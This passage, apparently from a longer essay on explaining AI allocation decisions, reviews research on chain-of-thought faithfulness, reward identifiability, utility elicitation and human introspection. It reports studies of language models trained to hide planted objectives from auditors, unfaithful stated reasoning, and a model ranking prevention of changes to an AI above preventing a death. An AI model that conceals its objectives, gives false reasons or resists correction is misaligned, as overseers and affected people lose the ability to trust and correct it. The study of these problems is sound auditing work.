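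Many allocation decisions are probably easy for a model. It can accept or reject a one-page loan application without a long calculation, so it may in effect have settled the answer before writing a word. Ranking forty patients on several criteria would take more work, and the text might then be a better guide to the reasons for the ranking. But Jia and Mu measured only whether the text influences the answer, not whether it contains everything else that does. For example, a paragraph about debt could determine whether someone gets a loan, while the applicant's religion determined how harshly the paragraph described the debt.

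It is also hard to tell which parts of a text affect a model's answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted solutions to maths problems many times from each step and recorded how often the model reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a step that suggested an error in the position of a point raised that rate from about 52% to 94%. An earlier, similarly worded step suggested an error in the setup and had no effect. Language models that read the solutions were far from reliable at identifying the steps that mattered. If the hospital reduced a long chain of thought to two reasons for Ana's letter, it could easily choose two that had little effect on the decision.

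Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, goes further and argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its internal states, which the text shows only in part. Wang makes an exception for systems that have to compute the answer from the visible steps. A hospital could build such a system by having a language model list each patient's conditions and then rank the patients by a published formula. Ana could check the list against her own records and the ranking with a calculator. The model might still list conditions more accurately for some patients than for others, but the hospital could test for that by having doctors make their own lists from a sample of the same records.

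### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly treat incomplete explanations as false. A readable text has to compress an enormous calculation, so it will always omit something.

Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the hint test on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the texts failed to mention it. They then gave those same texts other tests. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots, reasoning that the text mattered if the answer changed. In another, they made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the texts that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through a text that never mentioned it. Similarly, religion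 might lead a model to write a harsh paragraph about debt, which then affects its decision. Both religion and the paragraph would be part of the cause.

Their other evidence is weaker than it looks. They generated many texts for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one model, with a hint attributed to a professor, the figure was close to 90% after 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single texts are often just incomplete. But if each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is already

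1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%

Ana gets only one letter rather than 16. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or in visual marks. That result looks more like real unfaithfulness.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove that the rest of a text is false. This matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know whether chains of thought are useful for studying models, but less to someone who was refused a loan. If the applicant's religion changed the decision and the letter mentioned only debt, the applicant has lost the chance to contest the most objectionable reason, whether the letter was unfaithful or merely incomplete. American lenders can't rely on that distinction either, because the commentary on Regulation B prohibits leaving out a principal reason.

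Researchers can get very different results even when they agree to look for mentions of a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 answers that had followed a hint.

| Method | Texts counted as faithful, all hints | Texts counted as faithful, sycophancy hints |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% |
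| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint served as a reason | 69.7% | 53.9% |

Sycophancy hints encourage a model to agree with somebody's opinion. The model's reasoning might mention that a professor favours B and then argue for B on other grounds. A keyword search counts this as faithful, but a judge that checks whether the reasoning treats the professor's opinion as a reason may not. The choice of method can change a model's ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the keyword search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude, with 68.3%. A vendor could honestly advertise the higher figure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% on the same two measures, compared with 39% in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, though the prompts and model version also differed.

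Young recommends that researchers report a range from several methods. It would also help if they said which property they were measuring. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates sufficiency, completeness and necessity, and measures each differently. A text is sufficient if a reader could work out the answer from it, complete if it contains everything that influenced the answer, and necessary if the model needed it to reach the answer. A patient who suspects that a decision rested on a forbidden ground needs a complete text. A text can be highly sufficient without being complete, since "your debts are too high" is enough to predict a refusal even if it leaves out another influence.

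It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a model's stated reasons are faithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compared ways of telling faithful texts from unfaithful ones. On one of the two models they tested, a language model that judged only the text averaged 57.5% across five datasets, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used the tested model's internal states averaged about 75%. A hospital that buys access to a model over the internet usually can't see those states, and Ana can't see them at all.

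She could still ask the hospital to run her record several times with a different address and see whether the refusals turned into acceptances, but she would think to ask only if she already suspected that her address mattered.

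## Whether a learned objective can be identified at all

Testing whether a person's address changed a decision is much easier than finding out what a system favours overall. An auditor usually has to infer the learned objective from the system's choices. Any set of choices fits more than one objective, and some pairs of objectives can't be distinguished by any number of choices.

### Three patients

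Suppose doctors rate three new patients from 0 to 10 on how badly they need care and how much they would benefit from it.

| Patient | Need | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 2 |

Suppose an allocator picks patient A over patient B, and A is both needier and would gain more from treatment. The allocator might be serving the neediest or those who gain most, since both rules favour A. A thousand more pairs like this one would not show which rule it follows. Adding a patient C, who is the neediest of the three but would gain least, would distinguish the rules, because C ranks first under one and last under the other.

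There are more than two possible rules, though. Suppose the allocator mixes the two considerations:

score = w × need + (1 − w) × benefit

A ranks above C if w is below 0.8, and C ranks above B if w is above 1/3, so an allocator that ranks them A, C, B could have any weight between 1/3 and 0.8. A new patient D, with a need of 10 and a benefit of 4, would narrow the range, because D ranks above A only if w is above 0.5. If each new pair cuts the range roughly in half, five are enough to fix the weight to within 0.02.

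This works only if the rule is a weighted sum of need and benefit. The allocator might ignore need above some threshold, or favour the young, who tend to benefit more. It might also make mistakes, so if it ranks C last, it may be prioritising benefit, or it may be prioritising need and underestimating how ill C is.

### Objectives that lead to the same choices

More cases can show whether a system allocates by need or by benefit, because the two rules sometimes disagree. Some other pairs of objectives always lead to the same decisions, so more cases can't separate them. The standard examples come from decisions made in sequence, where a system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′, and receives a reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total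 discounted reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that anyone can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step without changing which policies are optimal. Here Φ, called a potential function, assigns a number to each state. The numbers can be anything, except that states where the process ends get zero.

Suppose a patient is waiting for care, and γ is 0.9. The hospital can give her home care, which leads to a full recovery, or ordinary care, which leads to a partial one. The original reward is 10 for a full recovery, 5 for a partial recovery, and 0 for home care itself. Let Φ be 2 for waiting, 6 for home care, and 0 once treatment ends.

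| Plan | Original rewards | Total | Altered rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care, then full recovery | 0, then 10 | 9 | 3.4, then 4 | 7 |
| Ordinary care, then partial recovery | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Starting home care now earns 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, and recovering from it earns 10 − 6 = 4. The 6 for home care cancels out over the two steps, so each plan's total falls only by the 2 for the starting state, and home care is still better by 4. The two rewards describe different values, because the original gives credit only for recovery, while under the new one home care also seems to count as good in itself. An auditor could not tell which reward was right by watching the system make these choices, however many times it made them.

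Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any other change might alter it, unless one knows more about the environment. In a known environment, many more rewards can fit the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data. They call a reward partially identifiable when even infinite data would narrow it down only to a set of candidates.

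A system's mistakes can help identify its objective. A system that always picks the best option reveals only which option is best. If it sometimes picks a worse one, and does so more often when the options are close in value, an observer can use the error rate to infer how close they are. For example, an allocator that picks A over B 99% of the time and A over D 55% of the time probably values D almost as much as A. This inference depends on knowing how errors arise, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data rarely fit such assumptions perfectly.

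If Ana's hospital only wants to predict what its system will do next month under the same conditions, it doesn't matter which candidate objective is correct, because they all lead to the same result. It can matter a great deal when conditions change. Suppose a treatment cures half the patients who get it. One objective gives 10 points for a cure and none for a failure, while another gives 5 points for providing the treatment, whatever happens. Under both, the treatment is worth 5 points on average, so the system would choose an alternative worth a guaranteed 6 points. Then a better drug raises the cure rate to 80%. Under the first objective, the treatment is now worth 8 points on average, so the system would switch to it. Under the second, it is still worth 5, so the system would keep choosing the alternative. The hospital could not have predicted from the earlier choices whether its system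 would switch.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a broad class of data, a reward inferred in one environment could take any value wherever the environment has changed. Their proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as the reward for a cure does. The result is especially worrying for a system that steers an economy, because its decisions would change the conditions under which people inferred its objective.

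The best remedy is more varied evidence. Combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows. Most sources from one environment leave similar gaps, so it helps to observe the system in several. The hospital could run its allocator on simulated patients with different cure rates. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar to study language models' economic preferences. It pools choices from a battery of tests because no single test reveals all the preferences.

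### Inferring a language model's preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to infer what language models favour. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and gave them in pairs to 23 models. They asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

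They then looked for a utility, a number for how much the model favours each outcome, that would account for the answers. Because the answers vary, each outcome x gets an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = F[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. If μₓ is one point higher than μᵧ and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit the answers, and the researchers check them against answers it hasn't seen.

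The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In free-text answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense and don't just repeat opinions from their training data.

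Their most disturbing results concern human lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare different numbers of people from different countries being saved from terminal illness, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Someone who asked GPT-4o directly might be told that it values everyone equally. The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, later used a similar method on newer models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that was roughly egalitarian across both race and sex.

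A ratio of ten to one would be outrageous if GPT-4o were choosing patients, but the calculation greatly magnifies small differences. If a is 1 for both countries, b needs to be only about 2.3 (ln 10) higher for Japan to produce a ratio of ten, and lowering that gap by 0.7 would halve the ratio. The question also leaves open whether the people in the other option will die, so a model could be picking the more welcome of two pieces of news rather than deciding whom to save.

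Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs. But none of these changes gave the model a different task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models to make the same kinds of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all.

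The broad order of the 50 outcomes barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving lives still ranked above receiving money, for instance. The exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and rates in two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Rankings of lives in different regions were among the least stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none when it had no task.

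There may be no single rate at which a model trades one life against another. A hospital still needs to know how its model chooses between patients, so it should measure the model's preferences while the model reads real records under the hospital's own instructions. The hospital would learn little from a questionnaire, whether the result was reassuring or alarming.

Forcing a choice can also create the appearance of a preference. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended, between 48% and 100% of answers to questions about stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model. Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this objection. Models often show indifference by always choosing the same letter, as GPT-4o did between $3,000 and a car. Asking in both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, which the utility model correctly treats as indifference.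 But this doesn't cover "it depends", because a model that would give the place to the sicker patient in one hospital and the younger one in another isn't indifferent, yet has no fixed ranking of the two.

These preferences also don't seem to work as goals that a model pursues in everything it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models and predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Blinded judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. The models could do better work, since the judges preferred texts written under instructions to try hard 76.8% of the time.

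This is good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as motives in the human sense. It matters less for allocation, where the choice itself causes the harm. If a model reliably picks one nationality over another when it allocates kidneys, it discriminates, even if it wouldn't write a better essay to help that nationality.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test methods for finding objectives by planting one in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). As *Diff Mining* (2026) describes, they trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model learned to give answers that would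 score highly if these beliefs were true, and further training taught it to hide this.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions. Ana can also only send questions, as can a hospital that rents a model over the internet.

*Diff Mining* examines the same model with a newer method, based on how training changed the probabilities the model gives to different words. The method found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the false beliefs. An auditor can use such words to decide where to look, but someone still has to work out what connects them.

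Testing on a single model provides limited evidence. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted the behaviours using either example conversations or invented documents about the model, then trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most tests also had one extra tool.

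With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse, and one meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it produced false confessions.

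How the researchers trained a model affected success as much as the choice of tool did. Average success was 51.3% on models trained on documents and less strongly trained against confessing, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations and more strongly trained against confessing. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor of a real allocator wouldn't know which group the allocator resembled.

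The scoring behind these figures was also lenient. The agent could name ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right, so even a successful run could leave a hospital with nine false leads. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available now, and a better agent might find more with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that thinking of the right hypothesis is hard, even though checking one is easy. In one case, a tool picked up signs of the planted behaviour, cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

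It is also unclear how well these results apply to objectives that nobody planted. Planting a behaviour changes a model in narrow ways that may be unusually easy to detect, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools which help with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. A planted objective also has an agreed description, written by the researchers, but there may be no sentence that captures an objective learned from hospital records.

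Looking inside a model could still distinguish between objectives that always lead to the same decisions, because they could involve different calculations. A network might use only its prediction of each patient's recovery, or it might also store a separate value for home care. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not whether the model values an outcome for itself or for what it leads to.

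### What the hospital can still tell people

Underdetermination is most awkward for those who want the stated reasons to be the real ones. Suppose the hospital writes to patient B that A got the place because A needed it more. That is true if the system gives places to the neediest patients, but false if it gives them to those who would benefit most. The hospital can find out by lowering A's need from 8 to 4, leaving A's benefit at 6, and running the system again. If B now gets the place, A's greater need made the difference. But no such test can show whether the system's objective values home care for its own sake or only because it leads to recovery. The letter should therefore leave out the ultimate aim and name the factors that changed the decision, which are much easier to identify. American lenders already have to do roughly this under Regulation B, which requires them to state the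 factors they considered.

Lazar's demand for explanation is more reasonable if the community only has to be able to rule out the objectives that would make the use of power illegitimate. For example, if someone tests a system on rich and poor patients who are otherwise alike, citizens can learn that it doesn't favour the rich without learning exactly how it weighs need against benefit. A requirement to know the one true objective looks impossible to meet, because behaviour never fully determines an objective. It would rule out nearly every learned system, and many human institutions would also find it hard to meet.

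People who think a justification is enough are the least affected by uncertainty about the objective in a single case, because a sound argument for choosing A over B remains sound under either objective. But the uncertainty still matters to them in later cases. A hospital that defends its choice of A by saying it serves the neediest has implicitly committed to putting C first, and it can't know whether the system will do so until it has tested the system on patients like C.

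If the whole system has to be justified, the hospital must either defend every objective that its tests haven't ruled out or run more tests. Skalse and colleagues' result about changed environments is a reason to repeat the tests when a new treatment arrives or the mix of patients changes, even if the model hasn't changed.

The hospital can also tell Ana how much the remaining uncertainty matters to her. Suppose its tests show that the system gives need a weight between 0.5 and 0.8, and Ben got the last place. If Ben beats Ana at both ends of that range, he beats her everywhere in between, and the hospital can tell her that the exact weight made no difference. If Ana would win at 0.8 and lose at 0.5, the decision depends on a trade-off that nobody at the hospital chose or can state. Her doctors then have a good reason to choose the trade-off themselves.

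## Whether human decision-makers know their own reasons any better

Doctors who choose the trade-off between need and benefit can at least say what they chose, but a doctor who refused Ana may not be able to say what motivated the refusal. People are often wrong about their own motives, and some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to expect a machine to do better.

### The equal-opacity argument

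Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make what critics call the equal-opacity argument. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The reasons people give for their decisions don't reveal the processes that produced them.
2. We accept those reasons anyway, even from judges.
3. Opaque AI systems can offer reasons that reveal just as much.
4. So it is a double standard to demand the inner workings of machines alone.

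In support of the first step, they point out that a loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds and find respectable reasons afterwards. They also cite a review that found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors in similar ways. A judge who gives only reasons she believes, as the duty of sincerity requires, can still be wrong about what swayed her.

Zerilli and colleagues argue against the kind of rule that a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018. The committee thought nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if that delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they want its strictness to depend on how much is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. They think a stricter standard for AI would probably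 be justified, however, if it became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

People may not notice the double standard because they overestimate how well they understand each other's decisions. Emma Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think this mistake is why opaque algorithms bother people more than opaque judges and doctors do.

### Choosing between identical stockings

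The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). The researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

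In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

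People also cited causes that had made no detectable difference. Students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib had no detectable effect on how moving they found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted it would have nearly the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson infer that people work out what would plausibly have influenced their judgements, as an outsider might, rather than observing the causes. On this account, Ana's doctor would probably be right if she said she had chosen a patient because he was close to death, but would probably be wrong about the effect of having read his file last.

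Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objected that the stockings study concerns what caused people's decision-making, whereas introspection gives access to the deciding itself. This may defend introspection, but it doesn't help Ana much, because she wants to know what caused the refusal.

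A better reason for caution is that the stockings were identical, so only something trivial could settle the choice, whereas two patients' records differ in ways that matter. The study is good evidence that people can miss a trivial influence, but weaker evidence that a doctor's stated reasons are usually false.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005) found a way to catch people giving reasons that couldn't be right. They showed 120 students pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the student's reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

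*This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) reports that the students missed 308 of 354 switches, or 87%. Most were confident afterwards that they would have noticed such a trick. The 87% includes some doubtful cases. In about 10% of the switches, students first defended the wrong face and later voiced some suspicion, according to UCF's *Thinking and Intelligence*. The team called the effect choice blindness and connected it with Nisbett and Wilson's work in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006). Other researchers have since tried the method on other kinds of choice, including investments and pensions in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*.

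A student who is tricked into explaining why she picked a face that she actually rejected can't be reporting the cause of her choice. So people can give convincing reasons without knowing the real ones. This doesn't show how often their reasons are wrong when nobody has tricked them.

Recent experiments also suggest that people notice more than they admit. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that people's pupils widened after a switch whether or not they reported it. The researchers conclude that people detect the switch but hesitate to mention it. Pupils might react without the person consciously noticing the switch, so this doesn't prove that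 people knew. If they did know, they understood themselves better than the original study implied, but they also defended choices they knew they hadn't made. Ana would get a false reason either way, though a doctor who knew the true one might admit it under close questioning.

### The level at which to explain a machine

If people's reasons are good enough despite all this, machines could perhaps give reasons of the same kind. *Explaining machine learning decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) proposes explaining a neural network as we explain a person, by what it believes and wants. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs, only that something in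 them plays a similar role.

A town council that limits the height of buildings explains its decision by stating the two or three considerations that weighed most with its members, without describing what happened in their brains. Zerilli wants explanations of machines to be just as brief and to let people predict the system's decisions at least as accurately as human explanations do. For example, a parole system's explanation might be that it rates offenders as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 for seriousness. From this, anyone could predict that an 18-year-old whose offence scored 7 would not be rated high risk on those grounds.

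Such an explanation can be enough to show that a decision is wrong, though it doesn't make a decision right. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which people could recognize as a bad reason without seeing the network's weights.

Zerilli accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation, such as malfunctions and correlations that nobody understands. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. This was probably because doctors treated them more aggressively, so it would have been dangerous to take asthma as a sign of low risk.

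The proposal has two weaknesses. Its standard of accuracy is how well people's own explanations predict their decisions, which Zerilli concedes may be impossible to measure. It also assumes that machines are too simple to have deceptive motives. Researchers have since trained language models to hide their objectives from auditors, so an operator can no longer assume that a model isn't deceptive.

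### A stricter standard for machines

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals can leave out what matters most. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in 2018 after a faulty sensor sent false readings to the plane's automatic stability system. One could say that the system believed the nose was too high and decided to push it down. But investigators also needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Engineers can often inspect and change a program's design, which they can't do with a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what algorithms decide and should, by default, hold algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers.

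Zerilli's exception for malfunctions covers the crash, but their second argument also applies to systems that work properly. A network that recognises dogs might combine the colours of several pixels into a feature such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this number. A simpler model might approximate it in familiar terms, but nobody could check whether the approximation captured the network's real reason. Günther and Kasirzadeh think we have to rely on explanations of the design for such systems.

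Those explanations would be of little use to Ana, who can't do anything with a formula like this, but they could help an inspector. An inspector can also test a hospital's allocator by changing its inputs, because each input, unlike a pixel, has a meaning.

This suggests a way to defend stricter demands without a double standard. Both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. A hospital can run Ana's record through its allocator a thousand times with different addresses, but a doctor given the same test would remember the first file. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people may have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive scrutiny, while machines do not. The same principle therefore requires more transparency from the allocator than from the doctor.

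### Reasons that become true after someone states them

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects the claim that people and machines are equally opaque, because people who give a reason also commit themselves to acting on it. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience, when she was really put off by his accent. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she may start giving experience real weight, so that the reason she first gave as a guess becomes a reliable guide to her later decisions.

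Choice-blindness experiments provide some support. In one follow-up that Peters describes, people who had defended a face they had not chosen later chose it when they saw the pair again. In another, researchers tricked people into thinking they had taken the opposite position on a political question. Many accepted the position as their own and often still held it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

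By comparison, a program might explain a model's predictions of reoffending by citing age when the model actually uses ethnicity. The program can't change the model, so its explanation will stay false until a person corrects it.

The evidence supports only a modest version of Peters's argument, and Peters doesn't claim that people are always more transparent. The follow-ups show people sticking to a choice or opinion, which is easier than applying a reason consistently to new cases. Others rarely accuse people of inconsistency, and Peters infers from this that people usually live up to the reasons they give. But noticing an inconsistency requires comparing a recruiter's decisions, and rejected applicants see only the decision about them. Even when the process works, it comes too late for the first applicant, whom the recruiter rejected for his accent. It can also make things worse, since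 a doctor who invents the excuse that Ana lives too far away may then begin refusing other rural patients for that reason.

The contrast with machines also depends on how the machine works. It holds for LIME and SHAP, which don't influence the models they describe. Peters adds that letting an explanation program steer a model would give up the accuracy that made the model worth using. But a language model can produce both the reasons and the decision, and developers can train it to act on the reasons it states. If the hospital's model gave Ana a false reason and the hospital then trained it to follow that reason, the statement would become true of later decisions, as the recruiter's did.

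Peters's distinction then separates deciders whose statements constrain their later decisions from those whose statements don't, rather than people from machines. A recruiter usually remembers what she said, and her colleagues can hold her to it. A model may carry nothing over from Ana's case to the next unless the hospital arranges it, and later training could undo the commitment. But the hospital can test the model's consistency on thousands of records. A person or a model can also escape the constraint by giving a reason as vague as "overall clinical need", which is compatible with almost any decision.

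### One hidden ground repeated in every case

An allocator can also make the same mistake far more often than a doctor can. Suppose 100 doctors each have an unconscious leaning for or against patients from Ana's district. The leanings average zero, but a typical one changes the district's chance of admission by 10 percentage points. If σ is that typical size, n the number of doctors and ρ the correlation between their leanings, the typical size of the average leaning is

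σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the doctors' leanings are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the result is 1 point, because they mostly cancel out. If one allocator with a 10-point leaning replaces all the doctors, the district gains or loses the full 10 points.

But people's biases often point the same way. With a correlation of 0.3, the average leaning would be about 5.5 points, and hiring more doctors would hardly reduce it. The preference for the stockings on the right wouldn't cancel out either, since people shared it. Having many separate people make the decisions also didn't prevent the gap in spending on Black patients that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

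Even when quirks cancel out across a district, a person can still lose her place because of one, but she can try elsewhere. If each of three hospitals has an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing Ana, the chance that all three wrongly refuse her is 0.8%. If they share an allocator that makes the same mistake every time, that chance is 20%.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions, such as a supreme court's, also affect millions of people. Because greater reach raises the stakes, they would hold a judge with that much power to the same strict standard. This is a good reply, but it supports strict rules for any allocator that many hospitals use.

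In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that the kind of opacity matters as well as the amount. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people will go on being racist in predictable ways. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. The loan models that favoured formal prose are a mild example. If the hidden processes in people are as uniform as Hill thinks, fewer of their biases will cancel out, but auditors will at least know which ones to look for.

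A hidden reason is also easier to detect when one system makes many decisions. Suppose a doctor decides on 100 patients, half of them from Ana's district, and admits about half of each group. A gap of 10 percentage points between the groups' admission rates would be no larger than the standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance. If an allocator decides on 10,000 patients, the standard error is only 1 point, so the same gap would be unmistakable. The hospital could then correct the allocator once for everyone. With 100 doctors, it would have to persuade each one separately, and most would sincerely deny that the district had influenced them.

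## What sincerity could mean for a machine that allocates goods

A doctor who denies that Ana's district influenced her decision may be wrong, but she is sincere if she believes what she says. It is harder to say what would make a machine sincere. Suppose the hospital's language model both chooses the patients and writes the letters. It gives Ben the last place, and Ana's letter reads, "We gave the place to another patient because his risk of an emergency was higher." For the letter to be sincere, perhaps the model has to believe this, or perhaps it only has to report accurately what caused its choice, or apply the same reason in later cases. Or it may be enough that somebody is accountable for the letter. A letter can meet one of these standards and fail another, so each needs its own test.

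### Saying what one believes

Schwartzman's judges are sincere only if they believe what they say. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, carry this idea over to machines under the name of honesty and distinguish it from truthfulness. For every statement S,

honest: the system states S ⇒ the system believes S

truthful: the system states S ⇒ S is true

Ana's letter is truthful if Ben's risk was higher and that is why he got the place. It is honest if the model believes both things, even mistakenly.

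Evans and colleagues would rather enforce truthfulness than honesty. Nobody has a reliable way to tell what an arbitrary system believes, and a developer who wanted a system that could lie could make its beliefs impossible to read. Enforcing honesty could also produce what they call "strategic delusion". Suppose the hospital rewards the model for letters that lead to few appeals and penalises it for contradicting its own beliefs. The model could satisfy both incentives by coming to believe that the winning patient always has the higher risk, in which case its letters would be honest but often false.

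Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a system could feasibly have recognised as such. Inspectors could apply this standard to Ana's letter without a theory of machine belief, by comparing the two patients' records and testing whether Ben's risk made the difference. Evans and colleagues also define an AI's lie without mentioning belief or intention, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no effort to make it true. If the hospital trained its letter-writing system only to reduce appeals, the false letters would be lies in this sense, even if nobody there meant to deceive anyone.

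A system can mislead with true statements, as Saint Athanasius did on the river. Evans and colleagues suggest asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. This could help Ana, but only if the hospital let her question the model and the model answered the follow-up truthfully.

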